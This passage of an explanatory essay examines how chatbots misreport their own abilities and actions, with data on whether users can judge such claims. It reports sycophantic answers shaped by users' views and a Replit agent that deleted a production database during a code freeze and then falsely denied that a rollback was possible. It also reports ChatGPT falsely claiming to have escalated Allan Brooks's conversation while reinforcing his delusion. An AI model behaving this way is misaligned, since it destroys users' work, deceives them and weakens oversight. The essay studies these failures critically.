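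Masnick showed that the same thing can easily happen to a critic. He told Claude that he was writing an article about how silly the Sanders video was, then interviewed it. Claude agreed that the senator's questions had almost certainly shaped the alarming answers, defended Anthropic's business model and said its reversal on the moratorium showed how easily people can manipulate AI. Masnick warns readers to trust his interview no more than the senator's. Many people would probably find the answers he got more sensible, but Claude had been given the purpose of both interviews in advance.

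A larger study suggests that chatbots adjust their answers even when users don't give a name or ask a leading question. *AI Pandering* (2026) used language models to simulate users with different political outlooks, who talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts and recommended different news sources depending on the user. The effect was strongest for users with extreme views. Because the users were simulated and the topics were political, the figures don't show how often chatbots adjust what they say about themselves. But a chatbot that states a fact about vaccines with more or less confidence depending on the user could do the same with a fact about its own abilities.

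The chatbots did not agree with their users right away. ChatGPT first told Schwartz that the answer depended on where the lawsuit was filed, and Claude's first answer favored targeted rules over a moratorium. Both men kept pressing until they got an answer they could use. A person who wants a particular answer can therefore push past a correct one without noticing, and experience with chatbots may even help them do it.

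Asking the opposite question is an easy safeguard. If Mumm had pasted in an essay and written "A student wrote this by hand, didn't she?", and the chatbot had changed its answer, he would have known to ignore both replies. Getting the same answer twice would have proved little, because a model can be consistently wrong. A better way to test a claim about an ability is to try the model on a case where the user already knows the truth, such as an old essay or a court decision they have on hand. Users can't test a claim about what a company is doing this way. They can only check it outside the conversation, as the Wired reporters did when they counted Grok's images.

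## A false "I cannot" and a false "I have done it"

The lawyer who relied on ChatGPT had barely used it before, and the same may be true of the professor. But in two incidents from 2025, AI misled people who were using it for more than ten hours a day. A coding agent told Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, that nobody could restore a database it had deleted, although the product the agent was part of could restore it. ChatGPT told Allan Brooks, who ran a small business in Canada, that it had reported their conversation to OpenAI, which it could not do.

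### The rollback that worked

In July 2025, Lemkin was "vibe coding", which means building software by telling an AI agent what to make instead of writing the code. He used Replit, which supplies both the agent and the database. According to his company, SaaStr, he had put in more than 100 hours over nine days when the agent deleted the app's production database, where its real data was stored. The database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. In a post of 18 July, reproduced by The Stack, he said this happened during a code freeze, when nothing is supposed to change.

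In posts quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent then told him Replit's rollback feature didn't cover databases, that a rollback was impossible in this case, and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin ran the rollback anyway, and it worked. Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin did so manually, while a Fast Company article excerpted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* says that Replit recovered it.

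The agent made two opposite errors in its answer. It understated what the product could do when it denied that the database could be restored, and it overstated the damage it had done when it said it had destroyed every version. The second error made the first more convincing, since there is little point in looking for a restore button if no copy is left.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly on 20 July and called the deletion unacceptable. According to NDTV, he wrote that Replit had backups, that users could restore a project with one click if the agent made a mistake, and that he would refund Lemkin. Replit also began separating development databases from production databases, which protects the data even if the agent's claims about it are false.

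Lemkin could have looked up the answer. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback as returning an app to an earlier checkpoint, including "any database changes". But the guide also said a rollback affected the "development environment", so a careful reader might still have wondered whether it covered production data.

### What an agent can know about its platform

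Fortune reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Both could be true, since a language model that lacks a fact will often make up a plausible answer. SaaStr's account says that the agent "lied", in quotation marks, and tried to conceal the deletion. But a false statement about rollbacks doesn't show that the agent knew the truth, which lying requires.

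An agent can learn about the platform around it from its training text, its system prompt, the descriptions of its tools and any documentation it looks up. The training text mostly covers databases in general. In an ordinary database with no backup, deleted data usually can't be recovered, and an agent that knew only this would have given roughly the answer Lemkin got. But Replit's checkpoints are part of the platform, and the user can restore one with a click. The agent may have no tool that does the same, in which case it couldn't tell from its list of tools that a restore is possible.

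The agent may not fill this gap through experience because, according to the guide, a rollback also discards the "AI conversation context" that came after the checkpoint. When a user rolls back an agent's deletion, the agent loses the part of the conversation in which it happened. The agent may therefore have no record of any successful rollback, even though a person who has used Replit for a year will remember the ones that worked.

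Lemkin also asked the agent to explain its actions. Tom's Hardware reports that it answered, in part, that it had "panicked instead of thinking". When asked to score its behaviour, it gave itself 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophe. These answers are no better as evidence than its claim about the rollback. A human programmer who had wiped a database might well say "I panicked", and 95 is a very high score for a loss that turned out to be reversible.

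### "Marked for human review"

Brooks had used ChatGPT since 2023 for things like emails and recipes, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) in his lawsuit against OpenAI. A complaint contains one side's allegations, but this one quotes the chat logs at length, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, independently studied the full transcript. In May 2025, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms. Over the next 21 days, it convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting payments and private messages. Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, spent more than 300 hours on ChatGPT in that time.

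Many of the replies that kept Brooks going were ChatGPT's claims about itself. When he wanted proof, it told him that its simulations had worked. When he asked whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop, it said that it wasn't and that he had already cracked 1024-bit encryption keys. According to the complaint, he asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him every time. He began to break free when he described the discoveries to a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, which said the chance that they were real was close to zero. A second chatbot is often little help, as when the programming agents shared the same wrong forecasts, but Gemini hadn't taken part in the three weeks of conversation that treated the discoveries as real.

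Brooks then told ChatGPT that someone needed to report this to OpenAI. According to Adler's post about the transcript, excerpted in *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025), ChatGPT said it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When Brooks asked whether that was true, it answered that his distress had automatically triggered an internal moderation flag and that it had also triggered one manually. A few hours later he asked for the status of the report, and ChatGPT said that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". According to the complaint, when he demanded proof, ChatGPT listed what the incident involved, including psychological harm and "False technical validation".

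Brooks was right to doubt the claim, but when he questioned it, the model only repeated it in more detail. A real incident report would contain a severity level and a list of categories, so a model trained on text about such reports could easily produce both.

The claim nearly persuaded Adler too. He had worked at OpenAI for four years and understood that ChatGPT couldn't file incident reports, but he told Nolan that its replies were so adamant that he wondered whether it had gained the ability since he left (*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, 2025). He asked OpenAI, which confirmed that ChatGPT cannot file them (Zeff, *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*, 2025).

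The automatic flag is harder to rule out than the manual one, because a company can scan conversations with separate software. OpenAI had helped to develop suitable tools. When Adler ran some of them on one of the conversations, they marked more than 85% of about 200 ChatGPT messages as showing "unwavering agreement". Zeff writes that it is unclear whether OpenAI was using such tools at the time. But a New York Times article excerpted in *Chatbot Psychosis* reports that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. The automatic flag was therefore probably made up too.

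OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. The company did not say in that statement whether ChatGPT would still claim to have reported a conversation.

### What each error costs

A person who believes a false "I cannot" gives up a remedy that works. Lemkin would have had to rebuild more than a thousand records, which would have taken far longer than trying the rollback, and one success would be enough to prove the agent wrong. If rebuilding the records took 100 hours and trying the rollback took six minutes, the attempt would be worthwhile with any chance of success above one in 1,000. A rollback discards any work done since the checkpoint, but the user can copy that work first.

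A false "I cannot" can also become true because someone believes it. Replit's *Data recovery* page now describes how to restore a production database to an earlier moment, but customers on the Core plan get only seven days of history. If an agent tells them that recovery is impossible and they believe it for two weeks, the history they needed will be gone.

A false "I have done it" can stop a person from seeking help elsewhere. Brooks mostly avoided this because he gave up on ChatGPT and wrote to OpenAI's support team himself. If he had believed ChatGPT, he would have been waiting for a review that it had made up. Adler found that the first personal reply, which came after some automated messages, explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. The complaint says that a support agent later acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards".

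Adler mentions another distressed user, who died in April 2025. He had believed he was sending messages to OpenAI's executives through ChatGPT, which had no way to pass them on. Someone in that position thinks the people responsible already know, and so has less reason to contact them or anyone else.

This kind of over-claim is also harder to catch than the under-claim in Lemkin's case. A restored database is visible at once, but a person who asks a chatbot to file a report sees nothing happen whether or not it files one. Getting no reply is weak evidence either way, and according to the complaint, ChatGPT had already given Brooks a wrong explanation for silence, telling him that the security agencies he had warned didn't answer because his discoveries were so serious. A trace outside the conversation, such as an email from the company with a case number, is better evidence. If there isn't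 one, sending a separate report takes a few minutes and does no harm even if the chatbot's claim was true.

Which error is worse depends on the situation. A user may lose a minute opening another program after a false "I can't translate this", but may lose a day's work by closing the window after a false "I have saved the file".

### Grok's reasons for its suspension

In August 2025, X suspended the account of the chatbot Grok. Once the account was back, users asked Grok what had happened. Hürriyet Daily News' *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* reports that its answers included technical bugs, X's policy on hateful conduct and wrong answers that users had flagged. Grok's answer to a reporter from the news agency AFP was that a July update had loosened its filters and led it to respond bluntly on topics like Gaza. Elon Musk, who owns X, called the suspension "just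 a dumb error" and said Grok didn't know the reason.

Musk had an interest in playing the matter down, but he was probably right about what information Grok had. A model has no record of a decision to suspend its account unless someone supplies one. Grok could only guess at the reason, though it may be natural to ask for its side of the story, as one would with a suspended person.

Grok's guesses were easier to spot than ChatGPT's inventions because Grok gave different people different answers, which they could compare. Brooks got one consistent story, but ChatGPT based each reply partly on its earlier ones, so the consistency was no sign that the story was true.

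### Why long use didn't protect them

Lemkin and Brooks were heavy users by any survey's definition, so experienced users can also be taken in by a model's false claims about itself. But heavy users see far more of these claims, so the two incidents don't show that they are as credulous as light users. Suppose one reply in 1,000 contains a serious false self-report. Someone who reads 20 replies a year will see one every 50 years on average, and someone who reads 20,000 will see 20 a year. Even if the light user believes every false report and the heavy user only one in ten, the heavy user will believe 100 times as many. Most of the incidents in the news would then involve heavy users, even though each of them is much harder to fool.

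Hours of use also don't teach people which tools a chatbot has. Brooks could judge the emails and recipes that ChatGPT wrote for him, but they didn't show whether it could contact OpenAI. Lemkin had spent his 100 hours building an app, which is a different task from recovering a deleted database. The AI literacy tests that Tully and colleagues used wouldn't have helped identify either man as vulnerable, because they have no questions about what information a chatbot can have about itself.

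Adler knew about ChatGPT's tools, so his first guess was right, but he wasn't certain because products change and he had left OpenAI in late 2024. He found out by asking the company instead of the chatbot. Brooks also tried to contact the company, but it took him several emails to reach a person.

Long use can even make a user's judgment worse. In the earlier calculation, a single "I can do this" raised a heavy user's estimate for a harder task only from 30% to 36%. If the same user asks 50 times and gives every reassurance the same weight, the estimate rises to 88%. This is only arithmetic, but it shows why it matters how people spend their hours with a model. Someone who watches programs pass or fail their tests learns what the system can do, whereas Brooks spent many of his hours reading ChatGPT's assurances.

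Neither man was simply credulous. Brooks kept asking whether the discovery was real, but for three weeks he took most of his doubts to ChatGPT. Lemkin doubted the agent's claim that a rollback was impossible and tried one, a test that the agent couldn't influence.

Lemkin had arguably trusted the agent too much earlier, when he relied on it to follow a code freeze while it could still delete his data. The Fast Company article warned that vibe coders might overestimate or misunderstand what coding agents can do. Within days of Lemkin overrating its reliability, the agent gave him an answer that understated what the product could do.

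### False reports in 2026

The largest count of such statements comes from a study of people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 such users, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages. The researchers had a Gemini model label the messages, and one label marked chatbot messages that misrepresented the chatbot's abilities, for example by implying access it couldn't plausibly have or actions it couldn't plausibly take. Gemini applied this label to 37% of chatbot messages in the average log, and to at least five messages in every log.

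The 37% is almost certainly too high. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with only 5 of the 14 messages that Gemini had given this label. Reducing the figure in proportion gives about 13%, but with so few messages checked, anything from 6% to 22% is plausible. The label also covers statements very different from a claim to have filed a report. In one borderline case, the chatbot said it could feel the user's feet on the earth.

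One user in these logs noticed that the chatbot kept changing its answer about what access it had ("sometimes you tell me you do, sometimes you tell me you don't"), but couldn't tell from this which answer to believe.

About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, the model Brooks had used, and 12% were with GPT-5. Moore and colleagues had too little data to compare the two, so their study doesn't show whether newer models misreport their abilities less often.

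Some newer products tell models more about their tools. Claude Opus 4.7's system prompt instructs it to search for tools before saying it lacks access, which is meant to prevent the false "I cannot". Replit's recovery page now opens with a pointer to llms.txt, an index that helps language models navigate the site. An agent that read the page before answering would find a table showing how to recover each kind of database. But an agent that has already concluded that recovery is impossible has little reason to read the page.

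Better descriptions of tools do less to prevent a false "I have done it". A chatbot could learn from them that it has no way to file a report, but an agent with an accurate list of tools can still be wrong about what it achieved with them. Qwen3.5-9B made this mistake when it reviewed its failed attempts at a terminal task. The strongest models may make it much less often. For any model, if the surrounding software logs each action and its result, a user can check the claim without asking the model again.

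## What developers tell models to say about themselves, and warnings shown to users

Companies that build chatbots write rules about how the models should describe themselves. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle questions with a false or unsupported premise. The professor's question to ChatGPT had such a premise, because it assumed that the program could recognise its own writing.

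In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. In a new passage on human oversight, OpenAI also tells models to make their errors and risks visible, according to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026).

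The version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier has a more concrete rule. When a model can't carry out an instruction, it should say so explicitly and then do the rest of what the user asked. A chatbot asked to translate a letter and post it should translate the letter and say that it can't post it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice. But OpenAI did weaken one rule about reporting actions. Since September 2025, the document has told models to avoid irreversible side effects where they can and to disclose them. Users can now explicitly override that rule.

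A model can follow these rules only if it has the relevant facts. Under the 2025 text, a message at the start of a conversation lists the model's tools and explains how to use them, but the model's record of the conversation may be incomplete. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, the software drops part of it, and the user may not know which parts the model still has access to. Developers who use OpenAI's models in their own software can also insert replies the model never wrote, so even an honest account of its earlier replies could be wrong.

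Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's constitution for Claude puts more emphasis on character and virtue, while OpenAI's document consists mainly of rules of action. In the constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic still asks Claude to be honest about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is and any mistakes it made.

In May 2025, Anthropic instructed its Claude 4 models, in their system prompts, to say they didn't know when asked about prices or message limits, and to send people to the company's support site. Prices can change after Anthropic writes a prompt, so the support site is the better source. The later instruction to search for tools before denying access is meant to prevent the opposite error, in which Claude denies having access that it does have.

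### Too modest or too eager

Both kinds of instruction are necessary because a model has only a rough idea of what it can do. Training or instructing it to be modest will prevent some false promises but also lead it to deny abilities it has. Training it to be helpful has the opposite effect.

Suppose users make 100 requests and a chatbot can fulfil 70 of them. The invented figures below show what might happen if its developer made it more modest or more eager without improving its knowledge of its own abilities.

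| | Modest version | Eager version |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly says "I can" | 50 | 67 |
| Says "I can" but fails | 5 | 20 |
| Correctly says "I can't" | 25 | 10 |
| Says "I can't" but could have done it | 20 | 3 |
| Share of "I can" answers that are true | 91% | 77% |
| Share of "I can't" answers that are true | 56% | 77% |

The modest version's "I can" answers are more reliable, but nearly half of its "I can't" answers are false. A user who trusts its "I can" should still try some of the tasks it says it can't do. With these figures, the modest version is better if a false "I can" harms the user more than about 1.1 times as much as a false "I can't". This is true of only some requests, so no single setting suits everyone.

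Customer feedback may push developers to make chatbots more eager. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and said the changes reflected user feedback. Many caveats are useless, and users notice those immediately. But they may never learn that a missing caveat would have saved them from a mistake, so their complaints are a biased guide to how many caveats a chatbot should give.

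A developer can reduce both errors only by making the model better at judging what it can do. Yang and colleagues did this for mathematics by rewarding a small model when its choice to attempt a problem matched its record. Giving a model an accurate list of its tools should similarly make its claims about what it can access more accurate.

### How well models follow the rules

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured how closely six of them follow it, using 596 short conversations to test 225 points in the document. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply from 1 to 7, guided by a short description of what a good reply would contain, and only a 6 or 7 counted as following the Spec.

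GPT-4o, the model that told Brooks it had reported his conversation, followed the rules in 72% of cases, compared with 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe also report improvement on honesty and transparency. Some improvement was to be expected, because OpenAI had changed the rules since it trained the older models. The top-scoring model also did the grading, which could have helped its score, although the researchers checked the grading descriptions against human judgements.

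These scores are only weak evidence about self-reports in particular. The test has fewer than three conversations for each point in the document, and they are simple, everyday exchanges. It also leaves out agents, whose false reports of finished work can do the most damage, though OpenAI tests agents separately. OpenAI published the results five months before it added the section on capabilities and limits. It would be more useful to test a model with different sets of tools, ask what it can do with each, and count false promises and false denials separately. A single honesty score could hide a change that reduced one kind of error but increased the other.

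### Labels that tell users how sure the chatbot is

Companies can also display information to help users judge an answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied two kinds of "factuality indicator": labels showing the chatbot's confidence, and links to its sources.

In a May 2025 survey of 1,000 US adults, 95.4% were at least "somewhat" confident that they could judge the accuracy of a chatbot's answers. But "somewhat" was the second-lowest of five options, and only 44.7% were quite or extremely confident. The survey didn't test whether their confidence was justified.

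The researchers surveyed only people who used AI at least once a month. They turned away 1,586 people who used it less often, which is more than they surveyed, so the results don't cover light users.

These regular users didn't seem to have much trust in what a chatbot said about itself. Asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots were the two least common ways they checked an answer. They more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources. Still, most wanted to know when a chatbot was unsure, especially about health (79%) and legal matters (77%).

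They might not agree on what a confidence label means. In earlier interviews with eight people under 30, some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or came from a source. One person thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already "double-checked", so there was no need to check again. ChatGPT had used the same word when it assured the lawyer that the invented case was real.

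For the main experiment, 5,151 regular users each looked at a screenshot of one exchange with a chatbot. It answered a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and its answer was either right or wrong. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of six designs:

- the answer alone
- a label saying that confidence was high or low
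- the same label in a more prominent speech bubble
- a confidence figure of 85% or 30%
- icons showing sources
- source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree"

People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. On a five-point scale of accuracy, they gave right answers an average of 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. By a rough calculation, a right answer would get a higher rating than a wrong one about 55% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. (They had little reason to look anything up, which most people say they sometimes do in real life.)

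None of the designs reliably changed accuracy ratings compared with showing the answer alone. But among people who saw a confidence indicator, answers marked high confidence got an average rating of 3.77, and those marked low got 3.62. The indicator affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right did. Its effect was similar for right and wrong answers, so it didn't help people tell them apart.

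Warren and colleagues showed high and low confidence labels with both right and wrong answers, so the labels could hardly have improved people's judgement. Their experiment shows that people respond slightly to confidence labels, but it doesn't test whether accurate labels would help. Steyvers and colleagues' simulation is better evidence on that point, because its wording matched the model's internal confidence.

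The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. The designs no longer affected trust, as one would expect, since participants no longer had to judge the answer for themselves. Trust rose by 0.45 points when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. It fell most when a wrong answer had a high-confidence label.

Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious labels may be preferable. Such labels might protect a chatbot's reputation, but they could make its readers less accurate. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, hedges added at random would have helped only if a substantial share of the hedged answers were wrong. A low-confidence label on a good answer also gives users who already underrate AI another reason to ignore the answer.

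Developers can also mark only the doubtful parts of an answer, but experiments on this have had conflicting results. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which this made people less likely to rely on wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones. In another experiment, marking uncertain words made people agree with the model more.

Sources give users something they can check. In another experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, people who checked the sources were better at judging when to rely on an answer, though they still sometimes relied on wrong ones. But many people don't click on sources, and one interviewee had followed links to websites that didn't exist. Sources are also little help with a chatbot's claims about itself, because no web page records, for example, whether it saved a particular user's file.

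### Disclaimers, lessons and practice

A general disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes", appears with every answer, so users can't tell from it which answers are wrong. In the screenshots about the blood pressure drug, the chatbot advised people to consult a healthcare professional whether it gave the right starting dose of 100 mg or a wrong one of 500 mg.

Warnings can reduce excessive trust in general, as Zhou and colleagues' detailed warnings about health information did. But a warning about mistakes won't correct a low estimate of what AI can do, and may lower it further. It also doesn't make clear that a claim like "I have reported this" may be one of the mistakes. A notice from the company that the chatbot can't contact its staff would have been more useful to Brooks than repeated reminders about accuracy.

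Short lessons on AI could correct both errors. A teacher could explain that a chatbot has no memory of how well it usually does, and demonstrate what the newest models can do. In Tully and colleagues' Study 5, people who knew more about AI rated its abilities slightly higher. That is encouraging, but it is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't teach anyone. If they are right that AI loses some of its appeal when people understand it, lessons might also make some people less willing to use it. Lessons modelled on their tests wouldn't address trust in self-reports, which the tests don't cover.

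Practice has the best evidence, provided that people find out how well the system did. With immediate feedback, Li and Steyvers's participants learned to interpret an overconfident AI, and Jones and colleagues' students became warier of a bad adviser. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the reaction to the correct answer also suggests that one known result influences people far more than a label does. That influence may be too strong, since people who see a single failure often conclude that a system is bad at everything.

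Someone who underrates AI needs to try a current model. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it said the model was available to eligible paying customers but not to people on the free plan. A light user who tried the free version that week to see what AI could do would have been testing a different model. A successful trial can also make a person too trusting if the chatbot does the task well but then describes its work inaccurately, so the user needs to check both the work and the description.

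### Replacing "Can you do this?" with a test

Suppose the treasurer of a choir has 300 photographed receipts to enter in a spreadsheet. She can test a chatbot on 20 receipts from last year, which she has already entered by hand, by asking it for the date and amount on each. Comparing the results with last year's spreadsheet takes a few minutes, whereas asking the chatbot whether it can read receipts would tell her little. If it says it can't read photographs, she should attach one anyway, because a single correct reading would prove it wrong.

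She can test its self-reports at the same time by attaching 20 receipts and asking for the amounts on "all 21". A reliable chatbot will point out that one is missing. If it invents an amount for the missing one, or says it has processed all 21, she knows not to rely on its reports that a job is complete. She can also ask beforehand how many receipts it expects to get right, then compare that forecast with the result to see roughly how much to discount the next one.

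The old receipts should resemble the new ones and include some that are creased, handwritten or in another currency. She shouldn't test only the ones that look difficult, because a chatbot may fail on receipts that a person would find easy.

A chatbot that misreads one receipt in ten still has a 12% chance of getting all 20 right, so a perfect score leaves room for many errors. Twenty correct readings show with reasonable confidence only that the error rate is below about 14%, and a 14% rate would mean 42 mistakes in 300 receipts. To be as confident that the rate is below 1%, she would need about 300 correct readings, as many as in the whole job. A test this small will usually reveal a chatbot that can't do the task, but passing it is only weak evidence of accuracy. She should therefore also compare the final total with the choir's bank statement.

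The chatbot that does the job may also differ from the one she tested. In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 reasoned on its "Extended" setting and didn't restore the old level until 4 February. That March, it made a smaller model the fallback for paying customers who reached their usage limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. A batch of 300 receipts could reach such a limit even if a batch of 20 didn't. Working in small batches and checking a few receipts from each would help her notice a change.

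A user can't check every chatbot answer against one she prepared in advance. If she wants to know whether the company will keep her receipts or use them for training, she can't find out by testing the chatbot, and its reply is only another self-report. She has to read the company's privacy policy.
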